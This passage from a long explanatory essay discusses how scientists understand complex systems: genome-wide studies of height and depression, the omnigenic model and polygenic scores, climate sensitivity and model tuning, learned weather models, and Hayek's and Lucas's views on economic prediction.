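Here yᵢ is the height of person i, μ is a constant, xᵢ is the number of copies of the letter (0, 1 or 2), β is the effect of each copy, cᵢ is an adjustment for age, sex and ancestry, and eᵢ is whatever remains. The adjustment for ancestry is needed because a population may be taller than its neighbours for reasons such as diet. Without this adjustment, any letter more common in that population would seem to make people taller.

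With a million tests, the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would produce about 50,000 false discoveries. Geneticists therefore accept a variant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million.

A variant that passes the significance threshold marks a region of the genome but may not itself affect height, because nearby variants tend to be inherited together and show the same association. To count separate signals, researchers fit neighbouring variants together in one statistical model and keep those still associated with height. They must then do the much harder work of finding which gene each signal acts through.

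### The failure of candidate genes

Before DNA chips were cheap, researchers could test only a few genes, so they chose ones with a plausible role. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, for example, so SLC6A4, a gene that helps transport serotonin, was an obvious candidate for depression. Early studies suggested that people with a "short" version of the gene were at greater risk, particularly after a traumatic childhood. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression but had few robust findings.

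CU Boulder's *Do 'depression genes' exist?* (2019) describes how Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most popular candidate genes for depression, each of which had featured in at least ten earlier studies. Using data on about 620,000 people, they looked for effects of the genes alone and in combination with childhood trauma or poverty. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. One of them, a gene for a dopamine receptor, was associated with depression in one large sample but not in another.

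Some psychologists objected that crude questionnaires about stress had hidden the real effects. Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested this objection with a simulation in *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses*. It showed that even if their measures of stress and depression each captured only 16 per cent of the variation in a good measure, they would have had a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting an interaction that was modest by the standards of the candidate-gene literature. In the real data, every kind of stress they examined also had a clear effect on depression, so the questionnaires can't have been worthless. *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* is slightly more cautious about the serotonin gene, concluding that if stress does bring out the gene's effect, it does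 so only in limited situations and the effect is modest.

The main problem was sample size. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of candidate genes and environments, and found a median sample of 345 people. The strongest common variant geneticists had linked to depression by 2018 changes the odds by about 4 per cent. A study needs roughly 34,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, even at the lenient 5 per cent significance threshold. In samples of a few hundred, most positive results will be due to chance, and journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. In Duncan and Keller's review, 96 per cent of first reports were positive, but only 27 per cent of attempts to repeat them were.

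*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people who had major depression with more than four million who did not. All the common variants together predict up to 5.8 per cent of the variation in people's liability to depression, and only in Europeans. The associations turn up more often than expected near genes whose products antidepressants target. So although the early researchers' evidence for particular genes was worthless, they may have been right about some of the biology.

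### Twelve thousand variants for height

Studies of candidate genes had little success with height. The first genome-wide study, in 2007, began with about 5,000 people and found one variant linked to height, near the gene *HMGA2*. The next few studies raised the total to 54 places in the genome, which together explained about 5 per cent of the variation in height, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. In 2010, a study of more than 180,000 people identified 180 places, which together explained about 10 per cent.

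Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants. They found 12,111 independent variants in 7,209 separate segments, which cover about 21 per cent of the genome. They also re-analysed earlier studies and parts of their own data to see how the number of discoveries grows with the sample:

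| People in the sample | Independent variants | Share of the genome in associated segments |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 14% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18% |
| 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21% |

In people of European ancestry, the 12,111 variants account for about 40 per cent of the variation in height. The average variant therefore accounts for 40/12,111, or 0.0033 per cent. The share that one variant explains is

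2p(1 − p)β²

where p is the frequency of the letter and β is its effect in standard deviations of height. If both letters are equally common, a share of 0.0033 per cent means that β is about 0.008. The standard deviation of height among adults of one sex is roughly 7 centimetres, so each copy of the letter adds or removes about 0.6 millimetres.

To pass the significance threshold, an estimated effect has to be about 5.5 times its standard error. The square of that ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of people times the variant's share of the variation in height, so an average variant has an even chance of passing in a sample of 900,000. The first 54 places in the genome that geneticists discovered had stronger effects. Each explained about 0.09 per cent of the variation, about 28 times as much as the average of the 12,111 variants. But few variants were this strong, so a short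 list of causes would explain only a small fraction of the variation.

Yengo and colleagues call their map saturated because variants inside its segments account for nearly all the heritability that common variants can explain in Europeans. In other groups, they account for more than 90 per cent of it. Comparison segments built around randomly chosen variants captured only about 27 per cent. However, common variants explain 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in height, while twin studies put its heritability at 80 per cent. Rare variants probably account for part of the difference.

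### The omnigenic model

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) pointed out in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* that the variants associated with a trait are spread across most of the genome and often lie near genes with no obvious connection to it. This pattern, like the dependence on thousands of variants, is hard to reconcile with the usual view that variants affect a trait by disturbing a handful of biological pathways. Boyle and colleagues proposed that a small number of *core* genes affect a trait directly, while nearly every other gene active in the relevant tissue affects it a little. These *peripheral* genes matter because cells regulate their genes through dense networks, so a change in one gene's activity slightly alters that of many others.

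Peripheral genes can together explain more of a trait's variation than core genes because there are so many of them. *Chargaff’s second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* puts the ratio of peripheral to core genes in the model at 100 to 1 or more. Suppose a trait has 100 core genes that each explain 0.05 per cent of the variation, and 10,000 peripheral genes that each explain 0.0035 per cent. Each core gene then explains about 14 times as much as a peripheral one, but the core genes together explain 5 per cent of the variation and the peripheral genes 35 per cent.

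Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, gave the idea a formal version. In simplified form, if γⱼ is the effect of core gene j's activity on the trait, and variant i changes that activity by bᵢⱼ, then the variant's total effect is

βᵢ = Σⱼ γⱼbᵢⱼ

A variant's effects through different core genes mostly cancel if their directions are random. If a variant alters 50 core genes by equal amounts, its total effect is typically about seven times its effect through one gene when the directions are random, and 50 times when all the changes push the trait the same way. Liu and colleagues argue that cells often regulate core genes together, which would let very weak effects from peripheral genes add up to most of the heritability.

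One criticism is that none of this was new. A quantitative geneticist interviewed in *Challenges in understanding common disease* did not understand the fuss, because the field had known for years that common diseases depend on very many genes. Other critics accept that regulatory networks spread effects widely but doubt that assuming a small set of core genes is useful. Boyle (2017) replied that geneticists had hardly discussed what the new findings meant for biology and could no longer expect every variant that affects a disease to have a straightforward mechanism.

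A rival explanation for the many small effects is that many traits combine several simpler ones. Diabetes, for instance, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin, so the genetic effects on all three also contribute to diabetes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, from the same research group as the omnigenic model, looked at traits that should be much simpler, such as blood urate levels. It found recognisable core genes and pathways, but also a very large number of weak effects spread across the genome. This fits the omnigenic model well and counts against the rival explanation, unless the simpler traits are themselves highly polygenic for some other reason.

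The height map gives more mixed support. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* cites earlier evidence that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contribute to height. Yengo and colleagues, however, place nearly all the effects of common variants in about a fifth of the genome. Earlier estimates may have counted stretches that are only next to an important variant. The 7,209 segments could influence a large share of genes, but the map is not evidence that every part of the genome matters.

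The omnigenic model, if it is right, explains why height has so many genetic causes, but not what a particular variant does.

### Prediction from a polygenic score

Geneticists can use the list without understanding it. A *polygenic score* adds up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect:

score = Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ

The score adds up the variants' separate effects, as if height were like a clock's weight, which is the sum of its parts' weights, rather than its timekeeping, which depends on how the parts interact. This works surprisingly well. The 12,111 variants can each take three values, so the number of possible combinations has nearly 5,800 digits. A lookup table would need an entry for each combination, while the score needs only 12,111 numbers. Height therefore depends on DNA in a very regular way, but with too many terms for a person to hold in mind. Economic forecasters face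 a similar choice between sparse models, which have a few strong terms, and dense models, which have many weak ones.

The best genetic score that Yengo and colleagues built uses about 1.1 million variants, most of them too weak to pass the threshold for statistical significance individually, and predicts 45 per cent of the variation in height among Europeans. The average height of a person's parents predicts about 44 per cent without any genetic data. Combining the two raises the figure to 55 per cent, because the score also captures genetic differences between siblings, who share the same parental average.

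In populations of other ancestries, the score based on the 12,111 variants predicts only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation. For people of mainly African ancestry, it averaged 11 per cent across two samples. About three quarters of the participants in the study had mainly European ancestry, and 5.5 per cent had mainly African ancestry. Yet the variants tend to have similar effects in different groups, so the biology seems to be much the same everywhere.

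Much of the loss of accuracy occurs because the score relies on markers, which are correlated with the variants that affect height but do not affect it themselves. Editing a marker would therefore not change a person's height. If a marker's correlation with a variant that affects height is r, the marker captures r² of that variant's contribution. For example, a marker captures 81 per cent in a population where the correlation is 0.9, but only 25 per cent where it is 0.5. Yengo and colleagues estimate that differences in these correlations, and in how common the variants are, explain up to 84 per cent of the loss of accuracy between European and African ancestries.

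### Growth genes and a treatment for sickle-cell disease

The positions of the 12,111 variants reveal some biology because they are not random. Yengo and colleagues compared them with the positions of 462 genes in which severe mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. Places with several independent variants close together were 2.5 times as likely to have such a gene nearby. The densest cluster has 25 variants within 100,000 DNA letters of one another, near *ACAN*, a gene for a cartilage protein. Severe mutations in this gene cause short stature.

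Researchers identified the broad groups of genes involved in growth, and so the kinds of biological process that affect height, much earlier than the full list of variants. About 250,000 participants were enough, and samples twenty times as large pointed to the same groups. Predicting an individual's height takes millions of participants, and even then the mechanism of most variants remains unknown.

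A genetic variant's small effect in an association study does not rule out a large effect from a drug that acts on the same gene. A common variant may change a gene's activity by 2 per cent, while a drug can block 80 per cent of it. If the trait responds in proportion, the drug's effect is forty times the variant's. *Challenges in understanding common disease* gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart disease even though many genes influence both cholesterol levels and heart disease.

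The gene *BCL11A* shows how an association can lead to such a treatment. In sickle-cell disease, a mutation in the gene for adult haemoglobin makes red blood cells stiff and misshapen, so they block small blood vessels. Before birth, people make a different form, fetal haemoglobin, which the mutation does not affect. Patients who keep making some fetal haemoglobin as adults have milder disease.

From 2007 onwards, association studies linked the gene *BCL11A* to how much fetal haemoglobin adults make. One of these studies examined 4,305 Sardinians. Later work traced the signal to about 3,000 letters of non-coding DNA inside the gene, according to *The Molecular Pathology of Non-Malignant Haematological Disease*. Laboratory work then showed that *BCL11A* normally switches fetal haemoglobin off after birth. Inactivating the gene in mice with sickle-cell disease reversed the damage, according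 to *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation*.

Disabling the gene everywhere in a patient would be dangerous, because the immune system and the developing brain need it. But the stretch inside the gene contains an enhancer, which raises the gene's activity only in the precursors of red blood cells. The treatment exa-cel uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut this enhancer in a patient's own blood stem cells, which doctors then return to the body. *Curative Therapies for Hemophilias and Hemoglobinopathies in Adults* reports that patients whose fetal haemoglobin rises above 20 per cent tend to stop having the painful crises caused by blocked vessels. British and American regulators approved exa-cel for sickle-cell disease in late 2023, under the name Casgevy.

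Fetal haemoglobin was a favourable case because doctors already knew the mutation that causes sickle-cell disease, had seen that fetal haemoglobin protects against it, and the path from *BCL11A* to the haemoglobin genes is short. The association study identified *BCL11A* as a candidate regulator and the place to cut the DNA, but experiments on cells and mice were needed to show what the regulator does. For most of the variants that affect height, nobody has yet done the equivalent experiments.

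## Climate: simple models and full simulations of the same system

Climate scientists know the laws behind their system much better than geneticists know what most height variants do. Air and water obey the equations of fluid motion, and laboratories have measured how gases absorb radiation. A full climate model applies these laws to every cell of a grid covering the planet. Nobody can follow in their head how such a model produces its weather, but the average warming it produces at the Earth's surface can be explained in one line.

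### The energy balance

Almost all the energy that enters or leaves the climate system does so as radiation at the top of the atmosphere. Sunlight brings in 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. The Earth reflects about 100 of these and sends about 239 back to space as heat radiation. If more energy comes in than goes out, the planet warms, and a warmer planet radiates more, until the two flows balance again. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, chapter 7 of the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describe this with the equation

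N = F + λT

N is the imbalance, or the energy coming in minus the energy going out. F is the forcing, which is the imbalance that a change such as added carbon dioxide would cause if the surface stayed at the same temperature. T is the warming of the surface air in degrees, and λ is the feedback parameter, the change in the imbalance for each degree of warming. In a stable climate λ is negative, because warming makes the planet lose more energy. (The IPCC chapter writes α instead of λ.)

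Once the planet has finished warming, N is zero, so 0 = F + λT and therefore

T = −F/λ

In the chapter, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide is 3.93 watts per square metre, and λ, estimated from what is known about each physical process, is −1.16 watts per square metre per degree. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which climate scientists call the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, is then 3.93/1.16, or 3.4 °C.

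The climate takes centuries to reach equilibrium because the oceans absorb heat slowly. Human activities had produced a forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre by 2019. If forcing stayed at that level, the equation would give an eventual warming of about 2.3 °C, but the calculated warming by 2019 was 1.3 °C. The remaining energy imbalance, which averaged 0.79 watts per square metre between 2006 and 2018, mostly heated the oceans.

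Such a short account is possible because energy is conserved and can leave the planet only as radiation. Storms, currents and forests affect the planet's long-run average temperature only through the total radiation at the top of the atmosphere, and that total changes roughly in proportion to the warming. The description is coarse-grained, like the gas law. A physicist can look up the constant for a thin gas, but climate scientists have to estimate λ, which combines the effects of all the atmosphere's complicated behaviour, from observations, past climates and full simulations. λ is also not quite constant. According to Forster and colleagues, it becomes less negative as the planet warms, and it depends on which parts of the ocean warm most.

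### Feedbacks, and the trouble with clouds

To a good approximation, λ is a sum of separate feedbacks. The largest is the *Planck response*, the extra heat that any body radiates when it warms. A simple body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C) emits σT⁴, or about 240 watts per square metre, where T is now its absolute temperature and σ is a physical constant. Warming it by one degree adds 4σT³, or about 3.8 watts per square metre. The chapter gives 3.22 for the real atmosphere.

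The other main feedbacks work against this loss. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Warming also changes how quickly the air cools with height, and scientists usually combine these two effects because they are closely linked. Snow and ice melt and expose darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds change in several ways. Adding the feedbacks one at a time gives these values:

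| Feedbacks included | λ (watts per square metre per degree) | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Planck response only | −3.22 | 1.2 °C |
| plus water vapour and cooling with height (+1.30) | −1.92 | 2.0 °C |
| plus snow and ice (+0.35) | −1.57 | 2.5 °C |
| plus clouds (+0.42) | −1.15 | 3.4 °C |
| plus vegetation, chemistry and other processes (−0.01) | −1.16 | 3.4 °C |

The feedbacks add up in λ, but their effects on temperature do not. Clouds add 0.9 °C in the table, but if they came directly after the Planck response, they would add only 0.2 °C, raising the warming from 1.2 to 1.4 °C. The warming due to clouds therefore has no single value, even though the equation is simple and every number in it is known.

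Clouds also contribute most of the uncertainty. The chapter gives a 90 per cent range of −0.10 to 0.94 for their feedback. With the other feedbacks at their central values, the lower end gives a warming of 2.3 °C and the upper end 6.1 °C. The same calculation for snow and ice gives 2.8 to 4.3 °C. The warming range for clouds extends much further upwards than downwards because λ is in the denominator, so each equal step towards zero raises the temperature by more than the last.

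One reason for the difficulty is that clouds have two large and opposite effects. They reflect about 47 watts per square metre of sunlight, which cools the planet, and hold back about 28 watts per square metre of heat radiation, which warms it. If clouds reflected 8 per cent less sunlight, the change would be about as large as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Different clouds also respond differently to warming. High clouds rise as the lower atmosphere deepens, so their tops stay at about the same temperature and emit no more heat, even though the surface has warmed. This strengthens the greenhouse effect. Low cloud cover over subtropical oceans shrinks, which lets in more sunlight. In colder regions, liquid droplets replace ice crystals in clouds, which makes the clouds brighter and reduces the warming.

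Many of these clouds are much smaller than a grid cell in a global model, so modellers represent them with submodels called *parameterizations*, which estimate the combined effect of small processes on the whole cell. The laws of physics leave modellers many choices about how to write these submodels.

### How the estimate narrowed

Svante Arrhenius calculated carbon dioxide's effect on temperature in 1896. Knut Ångström objected in 1900 that the atmosphere already absorbed all the radiation it could, so more carbon dioxide would make no difference. Scientists took about half a century to understand why he was wrong.

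Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published the first convincing modern calculation in 1967. They simulated a single column of air that stood for the whole atmosphere and let it hold more water vapour as it warmed. In their model, doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by a little over 2 °C, close to the second row of the table. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, with a few early global models to compare, put the warming from a doubling between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC's 2013 report gave the same range.

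Climate centres regularly run the same experiments and compare the results, but Forster and colleagues report that decades of development have not made the models' climate sensitivities converge systematically. The spread was wider in the latest generation they assessed than in the one before, and some of the new models had sensitivities above 5 °C. For this reason, and because they had already used the models elsewhere in the assessment, they did not count the models' own sensitivities as separate evidence.

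Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) narrowed the range in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* by combining three kinds of evidence: the understanding of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. They found a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when they varied their assumptions. All three kinds of evidence were hard to reconcile with a value below 2 °C, and past climates gave the strongest evidence against a value above 4.5 °C.

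Combining independent lines of evidence can strengthen a conclusion because their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose researchers start with even odds that the sensitivity is below 2 °C, and one line of evidence reduces the odds to 1 to 4, a chance of 20 per cent. A second, independent line of the same strength reduces the odds to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6 per cent. The result depends on how independent the lines are and on the starting odds, which researchers have to choose. Critics have disputed Sherwood and colleagues' choice.

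The recorded warming mainly limits the lower end of the sensitivity range. So far, the sea has warmed relatively strongly in tropical regions where air rises, and this pattern makes the planet shed extra heat efficiently. In the long run, scientists expect more warming in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, which would make λ less negative. A sensitivity calculated from the record alone could therefore be too low.

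Forster and colleagues added a fourth kind of evidence, called an *emergent constraint*. Researchers look for an observable quantity that correlates with sensitivity across many models, then use its measured value to estimate the real sensitivity. One study used the warming since 1975 and gave a best estimate of 2.6 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.0 °C. The correlation needs a physical explanation, because searching a collection of models can turn up thousands of statistically significant correlations by chance.

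The IPCC's combined estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. A sensitivity of 3 °C corresponds to a λ of about −1.3. Studying individual feedbacks alone would have given a very likely range of 2.1 to 7.7 °C, so most of the improvement at the upper end came from the other evidence. The chapter also reports that the uncertainty in the cloud feedback had fallen by about half since 2013.

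### Held's hierarchy of models

The energy balance and the full simulation describe the same planet, but it is hard to connect the two. In his influential 2005 essay *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, the atmospheric scientist Isaac Held argued that scientists understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones, and therefore need a hierarchy of models in which they can add or remove one important source of complexity at a time and see what changes.

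He envied biologists because they could find such a hierarchy in nature, from bacteria to fruit flies, mice and people. Because of evolution, much of what they learn from a simple organism also applies to its more complex relatives, and they have made faster progress by concentrating on a few species. Climate scientists have only a handful of other planets to study, each with its own peculiarities, so they have to build their simple systems themselves and persuade colleagues to spend years on the same ones.

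Held's candidate for the *E. coli* of climate models dates from 1956. It divides the atmosphere into two layers and leaves out water vapour, but still produces the unstable winds that create mid-latitude weather systems. Eos' *An example of a climate model hierarchy* describes another benchmark, which Held and Max Suarez published in 1994. It keeps the full equations for air motion but replaces sunlight, clouds and rain with a simple rule that pulls the temperature back towards a fixed pattern. If a problem in a full model also appears in this one, clouds can't be its only cause.

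Held also considered the objection that modellers may not need to understand the whole model if they can test each part separately. Such testing works for the part that calculates how clear air absorbs radiation, because modellers can check it against very detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements. It works much less well for the part that represents the rising moist air that produces thunderstorms. Modellers had not agreed on how to represent this air, despite several large observation campaigns, and Held described much of their work as tinkering. He argued that some understanding of the whole model would make the tinkering less random. For example, a modeller who knows which feature of a rain scheme causes a false band of rain over the Pacific can change that feature first.

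In his view, a good simple model is elegant, meaning that it is only as elaborate as it has to be. Elegant models can remain useful for generations, while faster computers soon make full simulations obsolete. He also thought there should be more full simulations, because each involves so many choices that a few can't represent the alternatives.

The analogy with biology gives biologists a little too much credit. The roundworm is about as simple as an animal with a nervous system can be, yet biologists still can't predict most of its neurons' responses from its wiring. Climate modellers can design the steps between their models, an advantage that Held mentions less. While a worm differs from a fly in thousands of ways, two climate models can be built to differ only in whether water vapour condenses.

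### Tracing errors to parts of a model

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg were more pessimistic, claiming in 2010 that scientists cannot work out how far each submodel contributes to a full climate model's successes and failures. O'Loughlin (2023) sets out their reasons in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The submodels interact continuously while the model runs, so its behaviour is not a combination of results that each would produce alone. Lenhard and Winsberg called this fuzzy modularity. Programmers also add *kludges*, inelegant fixes that improve the whole model's performance at the time but may not work elsewhere. These become hard to remove because later parts of the model depend on them.

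For evidence, Lenhard and Winsberg pointed to projects that compared many models. The organisers had hoped to attribute errors to particular submodels, but largely postponed or dropped the attempt. The two philosophers concluded that different models would probably keep giving different forecasts.

O'Loughlin objects that Lenhard and Winsberg themselves accept that scientists have traced some errors, which does not fit the claim that errors can't be traced. O'Loughlin adds that their evidence comes from comparisons of dozens of models, where knowledge is spread across many institutions, so the difficulty may lie in the comparisons rather than in the structure of each model. Scientists have also diagnosed errors in single models. When researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States gave a model new emissions data, it produced surface temperatures that were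 too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the components that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols, small particles in the air.

Someone on the other side could reply that this does not establish how much of the error came from the clouds and how much from their interaction with everything else. O'Loughlin answers that such a reply would rule out any diagnosis and make it pointless to look at examples. He is right about that, but Lenhard and Winsberg have a point about the difficulty of dividing up the error. Even in the one-line energy balance, clouds add either 0.2 or 0.9 °C depending on the order of the calculation. Where parts interact, there may be no exact way to divide the error among them. Modellers can repair a model without such a division, since they only need to know which change removes the error without causing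 worse ones.

The latest models with very high equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) are a good test of the dispute, and *Fixing high ECS models* (2022) revisits the philosophers' argument in light of them. Many older models had too little liquid water in the cold clouds over the Southern Ocean, so the clouds reflected too little sunlight. Modellers corrected this using laboratory, field and satellite measurements. But clouds with more liquid have less ice to lose as the climate warms, so they brighten less, and in some models the sensitivity rose. Forster and colleagues have medium confidence in this explanation.

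So scientists could trace a change in the behaviour of whole models to one kind of cloud, which is hard to explain if Lenhard and Winsberg's claim is true. But Lenhard and Winsberg were right that improving one part of a model does not necessarily improve the whole. The more realistic clouds pushed some models outside the range that other evidence supports, possibly because the old error had been offsetting another. The two philosophers also expected models to keep disagreeing, and so far they have.

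### Tuning

Some numbers in the submodels are poorly known, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers adjust them until the model as a whole behaves realistically, which they call *tuning*. They often tune for the radiation at the top of the atmosphere. An error of one watt per square metre there would be larger than the real imbalance between incoming and outgoing radiation, and would make the simulated planet drift towards the wrong temperature. Some groups tune their models to satellite measurements of this radiation. The IPCC chapter points out that a good match with those measurements therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is accurate.

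Past warming can also influence model development. When a model gives odd results at this stage, its builders may retune, reconfigure or abandon it, and may never publish those results. Retuning or reconfiguring the model may change its sensitivity, whether or not the builders intend it.

A model can also match the past for the wrong reasons. Aerosols from pollution cool the planet, but nobody knows precisely by how much. Suppose greenhouse gases contribute a forcing of 3.8 watts per square metre. In one model, aerosols offset 0.8 of this, and each remaining watt has so far caused 0.4 °C of warming. In another, aerosols offset 1.8, and each remaining watt has caused 0.6 °C. Both models show 1.2 °C of warming. If countries eliminate the aerosols, the same rates give 1.5 °C in the first model and 2.3 °C in the second. Sloppy models in biology have the same weakness.

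Real models do compensate in this way, and models with high and low sensitivities can both reproduce the warming since 1850. The warming since the 1970s distinguishes them better, because the global cooling effect of aerosols changed less in that period. High-sensitivity models generally warm more since then than the planet did. The few that scientists have run for past climates, such as the last ice age, also give results outside the range that the geological evidence allows.

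### Projections of temperature and of rain

Modellers know the past when they build their models, so projections made in advance are a better test. In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten of the 17 agreed with observations. Some of the others were wrong because they assumed too much or too little future pollution, which is an error in F and not in how the climate responds to it. When Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 of the 17 agreed.

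This is a good record, especially as several of the early models were very simple. It also fits the energy balance, which predicts that a model can get the average temperature about right with reasonable values for two numbers and an allowance for heat going into the ocean.

Regional rainfall is much harder to project, and for many regions models differ even on whether it will increase or decrease. Rain depends on where moist air rises and which way the winds carry it. If a band of tropical rain moves a few hundred kilometres north, the global average may hardly change, while some farmers get floods and others a drought. A local forecast has to account for these shifts, because no conservation law makes them irrelevant at that scale.

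Held's essay describes an experiment that shows how much small modelling choices matter. Dargan Frierson and colleagues built a model of a simplified planet with a uniform surface, where water vapour and clouds had no effect on radiation. They ran it with three different schemes for representing rising moist air, and each produced a tropical rain belt with a clearly different structure. A full model also includes continents, mountains and sea ice, and its builders must still choose one of these schemes.

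Some of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model. Researchers have run individual models many times with the same greenhouse gases but slightly different starting conditions. *Futures of climate modeling* reports that these runs have shown that natural variability is an important source of uncertainty in regional predictions. A region may have a wet decade in one run and a dry one in the next, even though the physics is the same.

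The global account still helps a little with local questions. Within a given model, regional changes in temperature, rain and extremes tend to grow with the global average, so knowing the global sensitivity better removes part of the disagreement between models. It removes less where local pollution, land-use change or natural variability matter.

### Weather forecasts without the equations

Some weather models can now forecast well without equations of motion. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running AIFS, an artificial neural network, in regular service alongside its physics-based model. Its developers trained AIFS on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. To forecast further, it repeats the process from its own prediction. The Centre reported that AIFS beat the physics-based model on many measures, including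 the tracks of tropical storms, while using far less computing power.

A network could forecast well by recognising familiar weather, yet respond wrongly to a change it has never seen. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested this in 2024 with Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. They altered its starting conditions in ways whose effects meteorologists already understand, for example by heating part of the tropics or adding a small disturbance to a smooth westerly wind. The model responded realistically. The heating sent waves into distant regions, and the disturbance grew into a storm of the usual shape. This is much better evidence of physical behaviour than a good forecast score, because the training data did not include those idealised conditions.

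Pangu-Weather had failed a different test the year before. In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances grow quickly at first, which is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail months ahead. Tobias Selz and George Craig found that such disturbances barely grew in the model. Anyone relying on it would greatly overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

Extreme weather is another weak point. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues trained versions of another learned model, FourCastNet, on data that excluded the strongest tropical cyclones. The model then predicted weaker storms in place of the most intense ones. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some strong cyclones there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans.

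## The economy: relations that change with policy and forecasts that need many variables

Climate scientists can project the planet's average temperature decades ahead but can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year. In *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that economists should expect much the same of economics. They can explain the principle on which a market works and predict the pattern of events it produces, but they can seldom predict particular events, such as the price of copper next March.

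### Explaining the principle

The theory of prices is an example of what Hayek meant. Economists describe a market with equations in which each person buys what suits them best at the going prices, and prices settle where supply equals demand. For a society of 100 people and 700 goods, Vilfredo Pareto counted 70,699 equations, 70,000 for how much of each good each person ends up with and 699 for the prices of the other goods in terms of one of them. Nobody could collect the facts about people's tastes needed to solve them all. But an economist can still use the theory to predict that if a government caps rents well below the market level, more people will look for flats than can find them, though not to predict who will go without.

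Hayek compared this to the theory of evolution, which biologists can't use to predict the next new species. The theory still rules some things out. He wrote that biologists would have to give it up if horses began giving birth to foals with wings.

An obvious objection to pattern predictions is that they are hard to refute. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred theories that a few observations could prove wrong. Three points fix a circle, so a fourth sighting of a planet can refute the claim that its orbit is circular. Refuting the claim that the orbit is elliptical may take six sightings, because an ellipse may fit as many as five even if the orbit has another shape. A prediction that printing money will raise prices "sooner or later" is even harder to refute, because it sets no date by which prices must rise. The introduction to a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena* describes this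 as a hard choice between testability and insight, in which Hayek was willing to give up some testability.

The introduction also suggests that researchers can sometimes have both, and gives chaos theory as an example. A simple formula for an animal population from one year to the next is

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

where xₙ is the population in year n as a share of its maximum and r is the growth rate. For r between 1 and 3 the population settles at one value. Just above 3 it alternates between two values, and beyond about 3.57 it mostly varies irregularly, so that a tiny error in the starting value soon ruins any forecast. Nobody can predict the hundredth value in practice, but anyone can check where the irregular behaviour begins.

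Economists rarely have a formula this good. Hayek stressed that they lack the data to fill in their theories. His position also implies, as *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out, that a theory may leave out so much that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. An economist whose pattern prediction fails can then blame either the data or the gaps in the theory, which makes the theory even harder to refute.

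Hayek did not think statistics could make up for this. He argued that someone who collected statistics on a population of computers would learn little about them without knowing the programs they run. Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor supports him. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek applied the argument to policy. Economists had strong quantitative evidence that employment rises with total spending, and many concluded that governments could permanently guarantee full employment by keeping spending high enough. Hayek thought the theory false and the policy harmful. He was too dismissive of the theory, since most economists now accept that a collapse in spending destroys jobs. But the correlation was poor evidence for a permanent policy, because people might behave differently once they expected it.

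### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this doubt into a precise argument. Economists had noticed that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high, a relation they call the Phillips curve, and some believed that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. A simple version that allows for expectations is

u = u* − b(π − πe)

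Here u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation, and πe is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices, all in per cent. u* is the unemployment rate when inflation equals what people expected, and b is how many percentage points unemployment falls for each point of unexpected inflation.

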